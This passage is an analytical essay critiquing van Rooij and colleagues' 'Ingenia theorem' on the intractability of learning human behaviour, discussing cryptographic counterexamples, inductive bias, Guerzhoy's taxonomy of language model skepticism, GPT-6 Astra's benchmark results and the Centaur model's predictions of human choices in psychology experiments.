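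Van Rooij has stressed that the distributions in the proof are polytime-sampleable. This addresses a different worry, that no realistic process could produce the hard distributions. It also helps to place human behaviour within the theorem's scope, because if people's brains compute their behaviour in a feasible time, that behaviour is polytime-sampleable too. But a distribution can belong to a class that contains hard cases without being hard itself, just as the easily solved 2-SAT formulas are also SAT formulas.

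The paper's remarks on domain generality suggest a better reply. Van Rooij and colleagues describe human intelligence as able to "incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems", and they note that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Some of those computations are hard to learn. Suppose Alice has memorised a secret key and uses it to encrypt her reply to every message. If secure cryptography exists, no efficient learner could predict her replies from samples, so at least some possible human behaviour cannot be learned efficiently.

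The theorem's condition is an average over all situations, so a program could fail on all of Alice's messages and still meet it by doing slightly better than chance elsewhere. Suppose that 2% of possible behaviours are acceptable in each situation, and that in 1% of situations the right behaviour is obvious, such as saying hello back to someone. A program that gets these right and chooses at random everywhere else behaves acceptably 2.98% of the time, almost a full percentage point above chance.

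The authors chose this low bar to make their result stronger. It does so for arbitrary distributions, but it makes the claim about human behaviour much harder to believe. They would have to show that no efficient method can learn even a small predictable share of what people do, or that this share shrinks faster than any 1/nᵈ as situations become more complicated.

### Whether the formal problem is easier than the real one

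Because Dr. Ingenia works under such generous conditions, the authors call their result a "gross underestimation" of how hard the real task is.

These conditions make the task easier, but the requirement to succeed on every distribution makes it harder. Real engineers only have to succeed on the distribution that people produce. A locksmith may be able to open one particular door even if no tool opens every lock, however good the lighting and however many attempts are allowed. So the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task only if requiring success on every distribution adds no difficulty, and the authors don't show this.

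Real engineers can also make up a situation and ask people what they would do in it, whereas Dr. Ingenia receives only random samples. Kolokolova's own 2016 learning algorithm depended on asking questions of this kind. Such questions could help in learning how people behave, though they wouldn't help much with well-encrypted data, because cryptographers design their functions to withstand them.

Neural network training has had a similar gap between theory and practice for decades. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-complete (in NP and as hard as anything in it) to decide whether a network with only two hidden units and one output unit can be set up to classify a given list of examples perfectly. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of adjustable numbers. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), which discusses the proof, points out that a worst-case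 theorem doesn't make every practical case hard. The theorem does show that the existence of a good network is no general reason to expect that anyone will find it. Van Rooij and colleagues make the same point to people who think AGI is inevitable.

The authors also expect learning to need an astronomical number of samples. Guerzhoy (2026) suggests in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that this expectation may come from comparing language models to n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting which words have followed the previous few. The number of possible word sequences grows exponentially with their length, so an n-gram model that looked far back would need an impossible amount of text. But if some program of at most K bits fits human behaviour perfectly, the obstacle in the formal problem is the time needed to find a good program, not a lack of samples.

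### Whether the proof can be repaired

The obvious repair is to prove the theorem for a narrower set of distributions that human behaviour might plausibly follow. Guerzhoy sees several barriers to this, beginning with the need for a mathematical definition of "human-like". If the definition is too broad, it will include encrypted data, and the theorem will again have no bearing on people. If it covers only the exact distribution of human behaviour, an algorithm that simply prints the right program will count as an efficient method. A useful definition would have to capture what all human-like behaviour has in common, which would require a much better theory of cognition than anyone has. Van Rooij and colleagues would find this difficult to dispute, since they argue that such theories can only come slowly.

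Another barrier is inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will probably predict 10, although infinitely many other rules fit those numbers and continue differently. Many image classifiers are biased towards patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right. If an engineer shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the files would contain just as much information, but this bias would no longer help.

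Guerzhoy argues that a proof about a particular learning system has to account for that system's biases. A possible reply is that the theorem covers every possible method, and therefore every bias. This is true only in the sense that each method fails on some distribution. If the distributions all had to be human-like, a method with the right bias might succeed on all of them.

They could also say that finding the right bias is itself an intractable search. The human brain is a counterexample, because evolution produced it. Guerzhoy makes a related argument in his paper on scepticism, presented at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. He writes that physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language, so if producing such organisms is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. He would sooner doubt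 that P ≠ NP, an unpopular position that some researchers hold.

This argument isn't very convincing. Evolution had no target to match, because whatever behaviour emerged became human behaviour, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to match behaviour that already exists. Guerzhoy's two options also leave out a third, that producing language users is an easy case of a problem that is hard in general. P and NP could then differ without anything extraordinarily lucky having happened on Earth. He accuses van Rooij and colleagues of overlooking this same possibility.

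One could also try to prove that some subset of human behaviour is unlearnable. Alice's encrypted replies would qualify, but other people can't predict them either, so an AI system that failed to do so would be no less human-like. To support the authors' conclusion, the subset would have to be both hard to learn and central to human thought, and Guerzhoy argues that defining such a subset is a barrier to the proof. Collecting the situations in which a system makes mistakes wouldn't be enough, because any imperfect learner makes some.

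The workshop paper mainly sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they propose. A sceptic may hold that human-level language is uncomputable, that it is computable but intractable, that a system couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data, that language models lack the capacity to represent it, or that it isn't computation at all. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of these arguments are about learning. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could represent one, so the question is whether it would learn to.

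Guerzhoy calls the argument by van Rooij and colleagues a typical example of this kind. He credits them with stating it formally, which made it possible to find a specific flaw. He also thinks that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone proves it is possible.

### What the performance of AI systems shows

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) checked the model's results against tests that researchers had proposed. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without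 written instructions. AGI Society noted that Huang hadn't said what he meant by AGI and that researchers have no generally accepted test for it.

These results measure capability, but the theorem is about matching human behaviour. A system that solves a puzzle in fewer moves than people do is, if anything, behaving differently from them.

Capability still matters for the theorem's weak condition, because anything a person might do counts, including giving a correct or sensible answer. There are about 10¹⁴³ ways to fill a 100-character reply with letters and spaces. Even if a trillion trillion of them were acceptable, random typing would produce one only about once in 10¹¹⁹ attempts. A chatbot that gave a sensible reply 1% of the time would therefore be far above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem", but this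 seems plainly wrong for ordinary conversation.

Their warning that a score depends on how researchers test a system has held up better. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard software, but 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning between requests.

The authors' best reply is that the theorem is about scaling, so success at any fixed size can't refute it. For the same reason, it doesn't show that existing systems must fail at the sizes they already handle.

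The authors also cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that apparent leaps in ability as models grow often come from the researcher's choice of metric. For example, a model that gets each digit of a long sum right slightly more often may seem to improve suddenly when only fully correct answers count. This is a good reason to distrust sudden leaps, but the underlying improvement is real.

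### Predicting people's choices

Centaur, a model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments, provides a more direct test. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained the language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments. This additional training took about five days on one chip. They trained the model on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

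The score for each prediction was −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. A perfect score is 0, and a blind guess between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%. Models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56, and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

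In one respect this test is stricter than the theorem's condition. In many of these experiments a person might choose either option, so any answer would meet the condition, but Centaur had to predict which option was more likely.

Centaur also did well on some experiments that weren't in its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with flying carpets, and another added a third option to a two-option gambling task. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict the moves of other players in economic games. It was right 64% of the time when the players were human, but only 35% when they were artificial agents with matched statistics. People had shown the same pattern in the original study. One would expect this pattern from a learner whose inductive bias suits human behaviour, which is the possibility that Guerzhoy says the proof ignores.

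Critics have questioned how human-like Centaur is. Predicting a person's next choice from their previous ones is easier than behaving like a person throughout, because each prediction starts from the person's real choices rather than the model's own. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some experiments by itself. They reported that in a task with two slot machines, it scored about as well as people and explored in a similar way. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reached a different conclusion about this task. People try the less familiar machine more often when they have several turns left, but Centaur didn't when it played by itself. In a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning, Centaur also kept following the old rule much more often than people do.

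In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that Centaur is heading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Van Rooij and colleagues would probably agree, since they deny that reproducing behaviour is enough to explain it. But the Ingenia theorem is only about behaviour, so Pirolli's criticism doesn't help to defend the theorem.

Another worry is that Centaur relies on shortcuts, such as noticing that a participant tends to repeat the same choice. Some researchers found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the record of past choices. Oh and Gobet (2026) examined this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* by training fourteen smaller models on the same data. They then blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, but left their past choices in place. This removed about 76%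 of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance, so past choices alone can't explain the smaller models' accuracy.

Oh and Gobet also found that model size made little difference on familiar experiments. Models with about a billion adjustable numbers, or fewer, could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. On eighteen new experiments, larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen models beat the best model that had not been trained on human choices. This somewhat supports the authors' view that success in familiar situations doesn't carry over easily to new ones. But the advantage of larger models showed no sign of levelling off.

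Van Rooij and colleagues could also object that pressing buttons in a laboratory is far simpler than everyday life. That is surely right, but n, their measure of how complicated a situation is, doesn't capture the difference. A typical session in Centaur's training data is over 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, or tens of thousands of bits. A friend's short remark is far fewer bits, but the reply to it may be much harder to predict.
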